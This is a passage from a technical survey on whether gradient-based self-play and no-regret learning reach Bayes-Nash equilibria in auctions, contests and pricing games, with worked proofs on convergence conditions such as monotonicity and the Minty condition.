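| Contest, bids published | Affiliated | 0.0039 | 0.0074 |
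| Contest | Risk aversion | −0.0019 to 0.0018 | −0.0020 to 0.0017 |
| Pricing, leader | Mineral rights | 0.0017 | 0.0072 |
| Pricing, leader | Affiliated | 0.0056 | 0.0189 |
| Pricing, follower | Mineral rights | −0.0805 | −0.0863 |
| Pricing, follower | Affiliated | −0.0740 | −0.0395 |
| Pricing, leader | Risk aversion | 0.0000 to 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.0003 |
| Pricing, follower | Risk aversion | −0.0058 to 0.0052 | −0.0048 to −0.0013 |

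The weakest result is for the contest with affiliated observations that the organiser publishes before the final. Pieroth and colleagues call the loss small in all the contests with interdependent information, but they report no payoffs for this one. A loss of 0.033 would be most of the 0.04 that a contestant earns in the standard contest, though the comparison is rough because the prizes differ. The losses varied little across the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.0020 for REINFORCE and 0.0012 for PPO. The average is therefore not the result of a few unlucky runs, and training more copies in the same way would probably not help. The verifier can overestimate a loss when it has too few draws, but this probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because it gave negative estimates for the mineral rights contest.

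Losses are moderately larger in the contest with unequal players than in the standard one. Two weak contestants have values from $[1,1.5]$, two strong ones have values from $[1,2]$, and each first-round pair has one of each. A loss of 0.008 is a fifth of the standard payoff, although strong contestants presumably have a higher payoff. Weak contestants with low values learned to bid zero in the first round, since they would probably lose and losers in that round also pay their bids. Those with higher values bid more than strong contestants with the same values. All four contestants played the final almost identically.

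In the mineral rights auction, bids rise sharply from the first sale to the second, as theorists would expect. A bidder who observed 0.5 and lost the first sale can infer that the winner observed more than 0.5, so the common value is probably higher than the bidder first thought. Pieroth and colleagues suggest this inference as one reason for the rise, along with the second chance to win, which lowers first bids even when values are private.

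Risk-averse contestants invested less in the first round, as they did in laboratory experiments by Stracke and co-authors. In the pricing game, more risk-averse leaders set lower prices, contrary to Wambach's 1999 prediction for firms that set prices simultaneously. The results probably differ because Wambach's firms do not know their costs, so a low price exposes them to a loss. In this game, each firm knows its cost, and a low price makes a sale more certain.

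Risk aversion also caused a numerical problem. With $\rho=2$, a loss of 16.5 has a utility of about $-10^{14}$, and the untrained strategies made losses of this size. Pieroth and colleagues had to rescale the payoffs before PPO could learn from them. Their version of REINFORCE already rescaled payoffs.

### Which equilibrium learning reaches

When a game has several equilibria, a low loss does not show which one the players have reached. Pieroth and colleagues use learning to select among them, arguing that an equilibrium players reach by adjusting step by step is a more natural prediction than one they do not. Two of their experiments show how much the selection depends on training details.

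In the two-stage second-price auction with three identical bidders, a shared network learned the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone bids $v/2$ and then $v$. When each bidder trained their own network, both algorithms consistently learned a different outcome, in which two bidders bid more than $v/2$ in the first sale, the third bid less, and all three bid their full value in the second. The estimated losses were between 0.0005 and 0.0009. The low bidder earned 0.2476 on average and the other two 0.2466, almost the same as in the symmetric equilibrium. Under first-price rules, separate networks still ended up near the symmetric equilibrium.

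We can confirm by hand that an exact equilibrium of this shape exists. Suppose bidder 1 bids 0 in the first sale, bidders 2 and 3 bid $v-v^2/2$, and everyone bids their value in the second sale, which is always optimal in a final second-price auction. If bidder 2 loses the first sale, they face bidder 1 in the second, whose value can be anything from 0 to 1, and expect to earn $v^2/2$. Winning the first object is therefore worth $v-v^2/2$ to bidder 2, and bidding that amount is optimal under second-price rules. The same holds for bidder 3.

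Bidder 1 does best to wait for the second sale. If the higher of the other two values is $x$, winning the first sale costs $x-x^2/2$. After waiting, bidder 1 faces the lower-value rival, whose value averages $x/2$. Waiting therefore saves $x(1-x)/2$ on average when bidder 1's own value is above $x$, and its advantage is even larger when that value is below $x$. Each of the three bidders expects to earn $\tfrac14$, as in the symmetric equilibrium. The learned strategies may belong to a different asymmetric equilibrium, since the low bidder need not bid exactly zero, but their overall pattern is not an artefact of the training.

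The programmer chooses whether bidders share a network. So if learning selects the symmetric equilibrium with a shared network and the asymmetric one with separate networks, the prediction depends on the program as well as on the market. Someone who wants to predict real bidders would have to argue that separate networks describe them better.

In the pricing game with affiliated costs, the result depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws in a run. The leader's price usually settled between 2.2 and 3.7, and Pieroth and colleagues interpret the different prices as different approximate equilibria. The follower learned to ignore its own observation and price slightly below the leader. The leader then almost never sells and earns less than 0.001 at any price in this range, so the gradient does not favor any of these prices.

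The price matters a lot to everyone else. If the cost is 1, the follower earns about 9.4 when it sells at 2.2 and about 17 when it sells at 3.7. The leader's estimated loss under PPO averages 0.019, many times what it earns, with a standard deviation of 0.040 across runs. So the leader could apparently have done noticeably better in some runs, and some of the variation in prices may not come from different equilibria.

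### What small games can show

Reaching a known equilibrium is a demanding test because the program is not given the formula. Standard algorithms have passed it in sequential auctions, contests and price competition, so they can find equilibria even though each learner's environment keeps changing. Private information and several stages are therefore not enough to make self-play fail.

But economists could solve these models because of convenient features, such as independent values and bids that rise smoothly with value, and these features may also make learning easy. In the affiliated contest, where estimated losses are largest, players' information is not independent, and no formula is available to check whether the error comes from the learner or the verifier.

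Tuning is also a problem in a new game whose equilibrium is unknown, because a researcher can't check a run against the equilibrium to see whether the learning rate is bad. They can only choose the run with the lowest estimated loss, and the pricing results show that this estimate can miss a loss of 2 per cent.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. If training failed in one run in four, all ten runs would still succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The games are also small, with only five bidders and four stages in the largest auction.

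### Evidence from other groups

According to Pieroth's list of publications, the Munich group has since applied the approach to newsvendor problems, in which competing sellers order stock before they know demand. Work from outside the group mostly uses different methods or adds an equilibrium solver, so it does not directly replicate the group's results.

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) trains PPO on takeover auctions in which the target is worth the same to all bidders. It compares PPO with neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns a best reply to the opponents' average past play and another learns to imitate the player's own average. One test auction has only five values and six bids, so the utility loss can be computed exactly. The paper's economic conclusions, however, come from ordinary fictitious play with the full payoff table, in which each player repeatedly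 best-replies to the opponents' average play. The program stops early if the players' total gain from deviating falls below 0.0001.

*DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) studies bidding over several turns and uses a separate solver, rather than self-play, to find equilibria. A network predicts the payoffs in each situation the bidders reach, the solver computes an equilibrium for those payoffs, and the bidders' networks learn to imitate it. Predicting payoffs for pairs of players instead of all players at once makes training much faster but represents the original game less accurately. Using a solver avoids the cycles of gradient steps within each situation, but the equilibria are only as good as the predicted payoffs.

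Larger auctions are harder to check. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses learning agents to study auctions in which bidders compete for bundles over many rounds. The game trees of these auctions are too large for traditional equilibrium solvers and for the backward calculation that supports the results above. The paper presents learning as a middle ground between computing an equilibrium and simulating bidders that follow fixed rules.

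### Q-learning bidders and sellers

The best-known evidence that learning can fail to reach competitive equilibrium comes from Q-learning, a simpler method that predates neural bidders. The learner keeps a table with an estimated value for each action. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the sum of the payoff it received and a discounted estimate of future payoffs. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random.

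Q-learning can settle near equilibrium in small games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran independent Q-learners and two related algorithms in a game where two firms choose quantities and another where they choose prices, both restricted to whole numbers. All three algorithms settled near the symmetric equilibrium, a quantity of 3 in the first game and a price of 4 in the second. The quantity game also has two equilibria in which one firm produces 2 and the other 4, but only because quantities must be whole numbers.

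In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), Q-learning firms set prices repeatedly and could react to the previous round's prices. They learned to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Such behaviour can be an equilibrium because a firm that undercuts its rival loses future profits, so the result is not clear evidence that learning fails to find an equilibrium. Such an equilibrium requires a game with no known last round, whereas the auctions and contests above end after at most four stages.

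Q-learning bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) often settled on bids well below the competitive level in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. This result is harder to reconcile with equilibrium.

Out-of-date estimates can keep bids low. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the item at 1 and can bid 0.2 or 0.4, with a coin flip to break ties. Each earns 0.3 on average when both bid 0.4, and 0.4 when both bid 0.2. A bidder who learned these two averages will keep bidding 0.2, although switching to 0.4 while the other bids 0.2 would win for certain and earn 0.6. If both bidders have stopped experimenting, neither will discover this.

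REINFORCE avoids this trap because each update uses fresh games against the rivals' current strategies and tries bids on both sides of the mean. It tests only nearby bids, though, so it can still miss a better bid further away. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that their first-price auctions became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, so they could update their estimates for bids they had not made.

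## Why the standard convergence conditions fail in auctions

In the experiments, self-play reaches equilibrium much more often than theorems about games in general would suggest. Either monotonicity or the Minty condition, two known properties of payoff gradients, would explain this, because each guarantees that suitable gradient methods converge. Bichler and colleagues checked the two simplest auction formats and found that the second-price auction satisfies only the Minty condition and the first-price auction satisfies neither.

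### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Suppose a player chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $-x$. The best choice is 0, even though the gradient there is $-1$, because the player can only increase $x$ from 0, which lowers the payoff.

A variational inequality extends this idea to all players at once. Let $DU_i(\beta)[d]$ be the rate at which player $i$'s expected payoff changes when $i$ shifts strategy a little in the direction $d$ and the others stay put. The strategies $\beta^*$ solve the variational inequality if

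$$DU_i(\beta^*)[\beta_i-\beta_i^*]\le 0$$

for every player $i$ and every permitted strategy $\beta_i$. No small step from $\beta^*$ towards another strategy then raises a player's payoff to first order. Every equilibrium has this property if the derivatives exist and mixtures of permitted strategies are also permitted. The converse can fail because the inequality covers only small steps, and a large change of strategy might still pay. It does hold if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy.

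In an auction the direction $d$ is itself a function, which specifies how much the bid changes at each value. If all bidders in a symmetric first-price auction use the bid function $\beta$, one bidder's payoff changes at the rate

$$DU(\beta)[d]=\int_0^1 d(v)\left[(v-\beta(v))\,\frac{g(v)}{\beta'(v)}-G(v)\right]f(v)\,dv .$$

As before, $G(v)$ is the probability that all rivals have values below $v$, $g$ is its derivative, and $f$ is the density of the bidder's own value. The bracket is the benefit of a slightly higher bid at value $v$ minus its cost. For two bidders with uniform values it equals $(v-\beta(v))/\beta'(v)-v$, the same expression used to change the bid function in the gradient update at the start.

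The slope $\beta'(v)$ in the denominator causes most of the difficulties below, because the benefit grows without limit as the bid function flattens. Bichler and colleagues therefore allow only bid functions whose slope is at least some $\delta>0$ everywhere.

### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Let $F(x)$ again list every player's own gradient at the strategies $x$. A game is monotone if

$$\langle F(x)-F(y),\,x-y\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

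which is the earlier definition of strong monotonicity with $m=0$. Imagine two groups playing the same game, one starting at $x$ and the other at $y$, and both following their gradients in tiny steps. The squared distance between the groups changes at the rate $2\langle F(x)-F(y),x-y\rangle$, so it never grows. If one group starts at an equilibrium and stays there, the other never gets farther away from it.

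The Minty condition requires only this last part. An equilibrium $x^*$ satisfies it if

$$\langle F(x),\,x-x^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for all } x,$$

so that the gradient never points away from $x^*$, wherever the players are. Every equilibrium of a monotone game satisfies the Minty condition, since $\langle F(x),x-x^*\rangle\le\langle F(x^*),x-x^*\rangle\le 0$. The first inequality is monotonicity and the second is the variational inequality.

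Both conditions ensure only that the gradient doesn't point away from the equilibrium, not that gradient steps get closer to it. In the $xy$ game, the gradient is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so both conditions hold with equality, yet plain gradient steps spiral outwards. The extragradient method avoids this because it uses the gradient at a trial point, and that gradient tilts slightly inwards. The theorems therefore guarantee convergence for methods of that kind but not for plain gradient steps.

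### Two auction formats

Earlier work had found violations of monotonicity in auctions with a grid of bids, but the grid itself could have caused them. Bichler and colleagues therefore worked with continuous bid functions. They assumed that all bidders are alike and share one strategy.

In a second-price auction the winner's payment doesn't depend on their own bid, so the cost term $G(v)$ drops out of the bracket. The equilibrium is to bid one's value. Setting $d(v)=\beta(v)-v$ gives

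$$DU(\beta)[\beta-v]=-\int_0^1 (v-\beta(v))^2\,\frac{g(v)}{\beta'(v)}\,f(v)\,dv\le 0,$$

which is the Minty condition. At every value, a bidder who bids too little gains from bidding more, and one who bids too much gains from bidding less.

Even so, the game is not monotone. The factor $g/\beta'$ determines the strength of the gradient at each value, and it changes with the bid function. The gradients at two non-equilibrium bid functions can differ so much in strength that the functions move apart. Bichler and colleagues also rule out quasi-monotonicity, a weaker property which requires that if a small step from $\beta$ towards $\tilde\beta$ lowers the payoff at $\beta$, a further step in the same direction doesn't raise it at $\tilde\beta$.

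The Minty condition holds for the second-price auction, so a method called optimistic dual extrapolation provably finds its equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ steps. Bichler and colleagues consider the method rather demanding computationally, since each step requires solving further variational inequalities.

The first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values isn't quasi-monotone either. The counterexample uses two bid functions. The first is $0.61v$. The second equals $v$ for values up to $\tfrac13$, then has a slope of $0.1$ up to $\tfrac23$ and $0.63$ above that. At the first function, moving towards the second changes the payoff at a rate of about $-0.0002$. At the second, continuing in the same direction changes it at a rate of about $+0.0007$.

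The Minty condition also fails here. Suppose both bidders bid $0.8v$ up to a value of $\tfrac12$ and $0.3+0.2v$ above it. Every bid is at least the equilibrium bid $v/2$, so the condition requires the gradient to push bids down overall. For values below $\tfrac12$, the bracket is $-0.75v$, which pushes bids down. For values above $\tfrac12$, it is $3v-1.5$, which pushes bids up. For example, a bidder with value $0.75$ bids $0.45$, already more than the equilibrium bid of $0.375$, but still gains by bidding more because half of the rival's bids lie between $0.4$ and $0.5$. Multiplying the bracket by the excess bid and integrating gives $-0.0094$ for the lower half of the values and $+0.0188$ for the upper half. The total is positive, so the gradient points away from the equilibrium.

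The same bend can be confined to an arbitrarily small range of the highest values. For example, if the bid function is $v/2$ up to a value of $0.98$, has slope $0.8$ from there to $0.99$ and slope $0.2$ after that, its bids are never more than $0.003$ from $v/2$, but the total is still positive. The Minty condition therefore fails in every neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

### If learning converges, it converges to the equilibrium

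Both conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so their failure doesn't show that learning fails. Bichler and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is the only stationary point of the gradient among bid functions with slope above some $\delta$, provided the density of values is bounded and stays away from zero. At any such stationary point, the bracket must be zero at every value. This condition is the differential equation behind the classic formula, and that equation has only one solution that starts at zero.

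So if symmetric gradient learning converges to an increasing bid function without flat stretches, that function is the equilibrium, not just a point where small changes don't help. The theorem doesn't show that learning converges. The bid functions could cycle, diverge, or approach a function with a flat stretch, where the derivative may not exist. The theorem also doesn't cover a run that stops only because the programmer shrank the step size.

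Bichler and colleagues then studied bid functions with only two parameters, so they could plot every gradient in one picture. The bid function has slope $b_1$ up to a value of $\tfrac12$ and slope $b_2$ above it, and in equilibrium both slopes are $\tfrac12$. In part of the picture, the gradients point away from the equilibrium. Paths that enter this region move away from the equilibrium for a while, then turn and reach it.

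With two parameters, one can check this by hand. Inserting the bid function into the payoff derivative gives the gradients

$$g_1=\frac{1}{24b_1}+\frac{3-2b_1}{16b_2}-\frac13,\qquad g_2=\frac{5-3b_1}{48b_2}-\frac{7}{48}.$$

The example with slopes $0.8$ and $0.2$ has $g_1=0.156$ and $g_2=0.125$. The first slope is already too high and rises further, to about $0.86$, and the distance to equilibrium grows from $0.42$ to $0.43$. As the second slope also rises, the upper bids spread out, so a small raise beats fewer of them and the first slope starts to fall. Both slopes then approach $\tfrac12$.

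For positive slopes, both gradients are zero only at $b_1=b_2=\tfrac12$. A path that starts with $b_1$ below $1.5$ stays there, and neither slope can approach zero or grow without bound. The flow changes small areas at the rate $\partial g_1/\partial b_1+\partial g_2/\partial b_2$, which is negative whenever $b_1$ is below $\tfrac53$, so areas shrink along these paths. This rules out closed loops, because the flow would map the region inside a loop onto itself and keep its area constant. With infinitely small steps, every such path therefore converges to the equilibrium.

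This reasoning works only in two dimensions. With three or more pieces, paths can loop even if the flow shrinks all volumes. The usual alternative is to find a quantity that improves along every path. The bidders' payoffs don't, because when two bidders share a common slope, their payoffs fall as the slope rises from $0.3$ towards the equilibrium.

### Shrinking the set of possible limits

Another approach is to study where learning can end up instead of the path it takes. When players use no-regret learning rules, their average play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If everything in that set were close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, average play under any no-regret rule would end up close to it, and we could show this without analysing gradients.

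With private values, bidders should have no regret at any value. This condition defines a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of bid functions in which no bidder, whatever their value, would earn more by committing to one fixed bid for that value. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) measures how far such a distribution can be from the usual equilibrium, using the expected squared difference between actual and equilibrium bids. The largest possible difference is the solution of a linear program.

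With 21 values and 21 bids, the program would need more than $10^{55}$ variables, one for each pair of bid functions. Ahunbay and Bichler reduced this to 194,481 by keeping only the joint probabilities of the two bids for each pair of values. Their smaller program can overstate the largest difference but never understate it, so only a small result is conclusive.

In all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, the difference fell roughly in proportion to the grid spacing for every distribution of values they tried. They also proved that the continuous all-pay auction has only one coarse correlated equilibrium in which all bidders always use the same smooth, nondecreasing bid function. This guarantees that average play in one form of self-play comes close to the equilibrium as the grid becomes finer. In that form, a learner uses multiplicative weights to draw a bid for each value and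 computes its payoffs as if all rivals had drawn the same bids.

In first-price auctions, the result depends on the distribution of values. Suppose two bidders occasionally both bid zero in the same round. Each wins half the time and pays nothing, so a bidder with value $v$ earns $v/2$. If the probability of a value below $v$ is $F(v)=v^\alpha$, the equilibrium bid is $\alpha v/(1+\alpha)$. A bidder who made that bid while the other bid zero would win for certain and earn $v/(1+\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, so that high values are common, this is less than $v/2$, and the bidder does better by also bidding zero.

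When $\alpha=2$, a bidder with value 1 earns $0.9\cdot\tfrac13+0.1\cdot\tfrac12=0.35$ per round if both bidders bid zero in a tenth of the rounds and play the equilibrium in the rest. The best fixed bid, about $0.64$, would have earned $0.335$. A tiny bid would have won all the zero-bid rounds but almost none of the others, earning about $0.1$ per round. Bidders with low values rarely win in the other rounds, so they would regret not having made the tiny bid. In Ahunbay and Bichler's examples, the bidders who coordinate on low bids are those with high values.

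They proved that the first-price auction has a single coarse correlated equilibrium of the same kind when $F$ is strictly concave, which means that low values are more common than high ones. A bell-shaped distribution violates this condition. They conclude that knowing only that the bidders have no regret isn't enough to rule out collusion in first-price auctions. This is a worst-case result, which shows that some sequence of no-regret play stays away from equilibrium but not that the algorithms people use produce such a sequence.

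Uniform values, with $\alpha=1$, are the borderline case, where the result depends on the grid. The equilibrium bid earns exactly $v/2$ against a rival who bids zero, the same as bidding zero too. A bidder can do slightly better by always bidding one grid step below the equilibrium bid, which saves money when the rival bids zero and wins slightly less often otherwise. With 21 values and bids at half those values, this deviation is profitable only if both bidders bid zero in more than one round in 43. So in the coarse correlated equilibrium farthest from the usual equilibrium, they both bid zero in one round in 43. On a finer grid the steps are smaller and this maximum frequency falls towards zero.

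### A smaller set for gradient ascent

Players with no swap regret reach correlated equilibria. In the same numerical tests, these equilibria came closer to the usual equilibrium as the grid became finer, for every distribution of values. But gradient ascent doesn't guarantee low swap regret. Its guarantee lies between those of no external regret and no swap regret, and *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) defines an equilibrium concept that matches it.

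Gradient ascent does better than ordinary no-regret rules because, in the long run, no shift in strategy that is the gradient of a smooth function would have raised the player's average payoff. This holds as long as the shift doesn't push any probability below zero. To see why, let $x$ be the player's mixed strategy, $u$ the payoff and $h$ any smooth function of $x$. A step $\eta\nabla u$ changes $h$ by about $\eta\langle\nabla h,\nabla u\rangle$. Since $h$ can't grow forever, the average of $\langle\nabla h,\nabla u\rangle$ over many rounds can't stay above zero. That average is also the rate at which the player's average payoff would rise if the player shifted the strategy in the direction $\nabla h$ in every round.

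Quadratic functions $h$ give two families of shifts, which Ahunbay and colleagues restate in concrete terms:

- The player picks a set of actions and, whenever they would play one of them, plays a random action from outside the set.
- The player arranges some actions in a circle and replaces each one with one of its two neighbours at random.

If the set in the first family contains all actions but one, the player always plays the remaining action, which gives ordinary regret. With a circle of two actions, the player exchanges them. Requiring no regret for such exchanges already excludes the run of No-tie Rock-Paper-Scissors that alternated between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, although the players had no ordinary regret in it.

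Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) extended the concept to private values in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*. In a Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium, no bidder gains from any of these shifts at any value. They proved that average play approaches the set of these equilibria when all players use projected gradient ascent, which moves each value's bid probabilities along the gradient and then back to the nearest valid probabilities. The set includes all correlated equilibria and is a subset of the coarse correlated equilibria.

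The main test uses two bidders with $F(v)=v^2$, one of the distributions for which ordinary no-regret learning allows low bids. The largest squared distance from the equilibrium bid $2v/3$ fell roughly as $1/(10\xi)$ on a grid with $\xi$ steps. With 20 steps, this allows a typical error of about $0.07$, a little more than one grid step. The distance would have levelled off if the set had stayed large.

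The evidence has several gaps.

- Nobody has proved that the set shrinks to the equilibrium, except where the larger coarse correlated set is already known to do so. On grids of up to 30 steps the calculation takes minutes, but Bürgermeister and colleagues didn't go further because of numerical instability.
- The set shrinks slowly when high values are very common or when bidders are nearly certain of each other's values.
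- For uniform values the distance zigzags as the grid becomes finer, because the bids $v/2$ fall on some grids and between the points of others.
- The learning theorem assumes exact gradients, whereas self-play programs estimate them from simulated games. Bürgermeister and colleagues expect the result to carry over, but they don't prove it.
- All the auctions have bidders with identical distributions of values. Without symmetry there is usually no formula to measure the distance from.

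The theorem also covers only time averages, but this matters less than in matching pennies, where the average can be close to equilibrium while every round is far from it. In the auction, the distance is the squared error in each round, averaged over rounds, and the equilibrium is a single bid for each value. If the distance is small, bids must be close to equilibrium in most rounds, so the players can't be circling far from it. They could still leave it occasionally, including in the last round.

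### Auctions with known values

Researchers can prove more when each bidder's value stays the same in every round, because a strategy is then just a probability for each bid. These auctions lack the private information that makes games in this field hard, but the proofs show how much the results depend on the bid grid and on ties.

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies bidders with whole-number values and bids who use "mean-based" rules. These rules, which include multiplicative weights, rarely pick a bid whose average payoff so far is clearly below another bid's. Convergence to Nash equilibrium depends on how many bidders share the highest value $v$.

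With three or more bidders who each value the item at $v$, the current strategies converge to equilibrium with probability 1. Bidding 0 is worse than bidding 1, so the bidders learn to avoid it. Once nobody bids 0, bidding 1 is worse than bidding 2, and this continues until everyone bids $v-1$. In the last step, three bidders who all bid $v-2$ earn $\tfrac23$ each on average, and one who raises to $v-1$ earns 1.

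With two top bidders, the last step fails. If both bid $v-2$, each earns 1 on average, and raising to $v-1$ also earns 1. So, at least when all other bidders have much lower values, it is an equilibrium for both to bid $v-2$, and also for both to bid $v-1$. Deng and colleagues proved that the share of rounds in which the bidders play some equilibrium approaches 1, but the bidders' current strategies need not converge.

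When only one bidder has the highest value, even the time average of play can fail to converge. If the two highest values are 10 and 6, bidder 1 bids 6 in equilibrium and bidder 2 bids 5. Bidder 2 earns 0 from every permitted bid, so has no reason to stay at 5. But if bidder 2 bids less, bidder 1 can win with a lower bid. The proof of non-convergence uses Follow the Leader, which always picks the bid with the best average so far and does not guarantee low regret. For multiplicative weights, Deng and colleagues report only experiments, in which the current strategies sometimes fail to converge.

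The tie between $v-2$ and $v-1$ depends on the particular grid of bids. If the auctioneer replaced the permitted bid $v-2$ with $v-1.9$, two bidders who both chose it would earn $0.95$ each, and either could earn $1$ by raising to $v-1$. Ahunbay and Bichler's paper on semicoarse equilibria proves that gradient ascent converges to equilibrium with three top bidders, and that with two, arbitrarily small changes to the list of bids are enough to restore convergence. It also proves that in price competition with a grid of prices, if at least two firms share the lowest cost and profits satisfy a concavity condition, the only semicoarse equilibria are Nash equilibria.

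Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin removed the condition on ties, at least for average outcomes. They showed that average revenue under gradient ascent is at most 2 below the second-highest value, however many bidders tie for the highest. The argument for mean-based rules doesn't apply here, because gradient ascent isn't mean-based and in some games keeps playing actions that are always worse than some other action.

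They instead look for a function $h$ whose rate of change is at least the probability that the top bidder makes the lowest remaining bid. Since $h$ is bounded, the average of that probability over time must go to zero. They then remove that bid, repeat the argument, and combine the functions from all the steps into one. With three top bidders, quadratic functions are enough. With one or two, they had to use cubic functions, for which nobody has a complete description like the two families above.

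Play may still be far from any of these limits after a realistic number of auctions. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, give the first polynomial bound on how long bidders without swap regret take to bring average revenue close to the second-highest value. With values up to 1 and bids in steps of $1/k$, average revenue is within about $3/k+\varepsilon$ of that value after at most on the order of $k^5/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $10^{14}$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, though revenue rose much faster in their experiments.

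The known guarantee for mean-based rules with private values is much narrower. Feng and co-authors proved in 2021 that two bidders with uniform values learn, with high probability, to bid within one grid step of half their value. But the bidders must first bid at random for a long time, and the probability of success depends on the length of this phase.

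## A proof of convergence for symmetric self-play

In October 2026, Bürgermeister and colleagues still called a full theory of convergence for gradient learning an open task. The following month, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener proved convergence when all players share one strategy and one update. Their theorem applies to the current strategy rather than an average over rounds, and it requires neither monotonicity nor the Minty condition.

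### The update in continuous time

Return to two bidders with uniform values who share the bid function $\alpha$. In each round, the bid at value $v$ moves by the step size $h$ times its gradient. Let $t$ be the number of rounds times $h$. As the steps become infinitely small, the update turns into

$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial t} = \frac{v-\alpha}{\partial\alpha/\partial v} - v .$$

The simplest case is a straight line, $\alpha=kv$. The right side is then $v(1-k)/k - v$, which is proportional to $v$, so the line stays a line and only its slope changes:

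$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \frac1k - 2 .$$

With a step size of 0.1, the slope starts at 0.9, falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.62, and reaches 0.508 after ten rounds. Near the equilibrium slope of $\tfrac12$, each step removes about 40 per cent of the remaining distance. The earlier bidders who learned only a slope followed the same path, because their gradient was a third as large and their step size three times as large.

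The slope can also start at 1, where everyone bids their full value, or at zero, although the formula then divides by zero. If both bidders bid nothing, one who bids slightly more wins for certain instead of half the time, so the gain is infinitely large relative to the raise. In the solution that Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener define for such cases, the slope leaves zero immediately, reaching about 0.325 at $t=0.1$ and 0.497 at $t=1$.

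### The error equation

Most bid functions aren't straight lines, and for these it helps to follow the error $y=\alpha-v/2$, the current bid minus the equilibrium bid. Write $s$ for the slope of the current bid function, which equals $\tfrac12+\partial y/\partial v$. Substituting both into the learning equation gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial t} = -\frac{v}{s}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial v} - \frac{y}{s}.$$

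The last term shrinks the error at every value, since it is negative where bidders bid too much and positive where they bid too little. The other term moves errors from lower values to higher ones without shrinking them. It moves them faster where the bid function is flat, because $s$ is in the denominator.

If the error curve is smooth and peaks strictly between 0 and 1, then $\partial y/\partial v=0$ at the peak and only the shrinking term is left. If the peak is at $v=1$, the curve rises towards it, so the moving term lowers the peak too. At $v=0$ the error is always zero, because a bidder with value 0 bids 0. So the largest error falls.

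The squared distance from equilibrium, by contrast, can rise at first. It does so for the earlier counterexample to the Minty condition, where the bid is $0.8v$ up to a value of $\tfrac12$ and $0.3+0.2v$ above it. The error climbs to 0.15 at $v=\tfrac12$ and falls back to zero at $v=1$. At $v=0.75$ the error is 0.075. The shrinking term reduces it at a rate of 0.375, but the moving term raises it at a rate of 1.125, because the shallow slope of the bid function above $\tfrac12$ makes the larger errors move quickly to higher values. Averaged over all values, the squared error is 0.0075 and initially rises at a rate of about 0.019.

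Meanwhile the largest error falls. Some bidders' errors are growing, but they started below 0.15 and are still below the largest error, though the gap is closing. The squared distance adds up the errors at all values, so it rises when a large error spreads to more of them, whereas the largest error doesn't depend on how many bidders share it.

### Trapping the bid function

The argument about the peak assumes that the error curve stays smooth, but it doesn't always. Bichler and colleagues construct a smooth, increasing bid function with slopes between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ that develops a kink before $t=0.005$. The flatter part of the function lies at lower values and moves upwards faster than the steep part above it, so it catches up and the bend between them sharpens into a corner. Flat stretches are also a problem because the gradient there is infinite.

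The proof therefore compares whole bid functions. Suppose one bid function starts below another at every value and the two later touch at some value. If they are smooth, they have the same slope where they touch. The speed of a bid depends only on the value, bid and slope, so both functions move at the same speed there, and neither can cross the other. The rigorous version uses viscosity solutions, a standard way of defining solutions with kinks by comparing them with smooth curves that touch them.

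This turns the problem into finding two curves that close in on the equilibrium. Shift the equilibrium up to $v/2+e$. Its slope is still $\tfrac12$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{v-(v/2+e)}{1/2}-v=-2e$$

at every value. The shifted line comes down at a rate of $2e$, so the shift shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ (with $e$ here the number 2.718…). The line below the equilibrium rises in the same way. Near $v=0$, these lines would leave the range of sensible bids between 0 and $v$, and the proof cuts them off there.

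A bid function that starts between the two lines must stay between them. In the example with the largest error of 0.15, every bid is within 0.02 of equilibrium at $t=1$. The argument also works for the kinked starting function, because it uses only the order of the curves.

### The theorem and its rates

For first-price auctions, the theorem assumes that

- there are $n\ge2$ risk-neutral bidders, whose private values are independent draws from one distribution on $[0,1]$ with a continuous density between $f_->0$ and $f_+$,
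- all bidders share one bid function and follow the exact gradient at each value, in continuous time,
- the starting bid function is continuous, never decreases, and prescribes bids between 0 and the bidder's value.

The bid function then converges to the equilibrium at all values together. Let $E(t)$ be the largest error at time $t$. It falls strictly until it reaches zero, with

$$E(t)\le e^{-f_-t}\ \ (n=2),\qquad E(t)\le\big(1+(n-2)f_-^{\,n-1}t\big)^{-1/(n-2)}\ \ (n\ge3).$$

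The step size may also depend on the bidder's value and current bid, within mild limits. This changes the speed of learning but not what it converges to.

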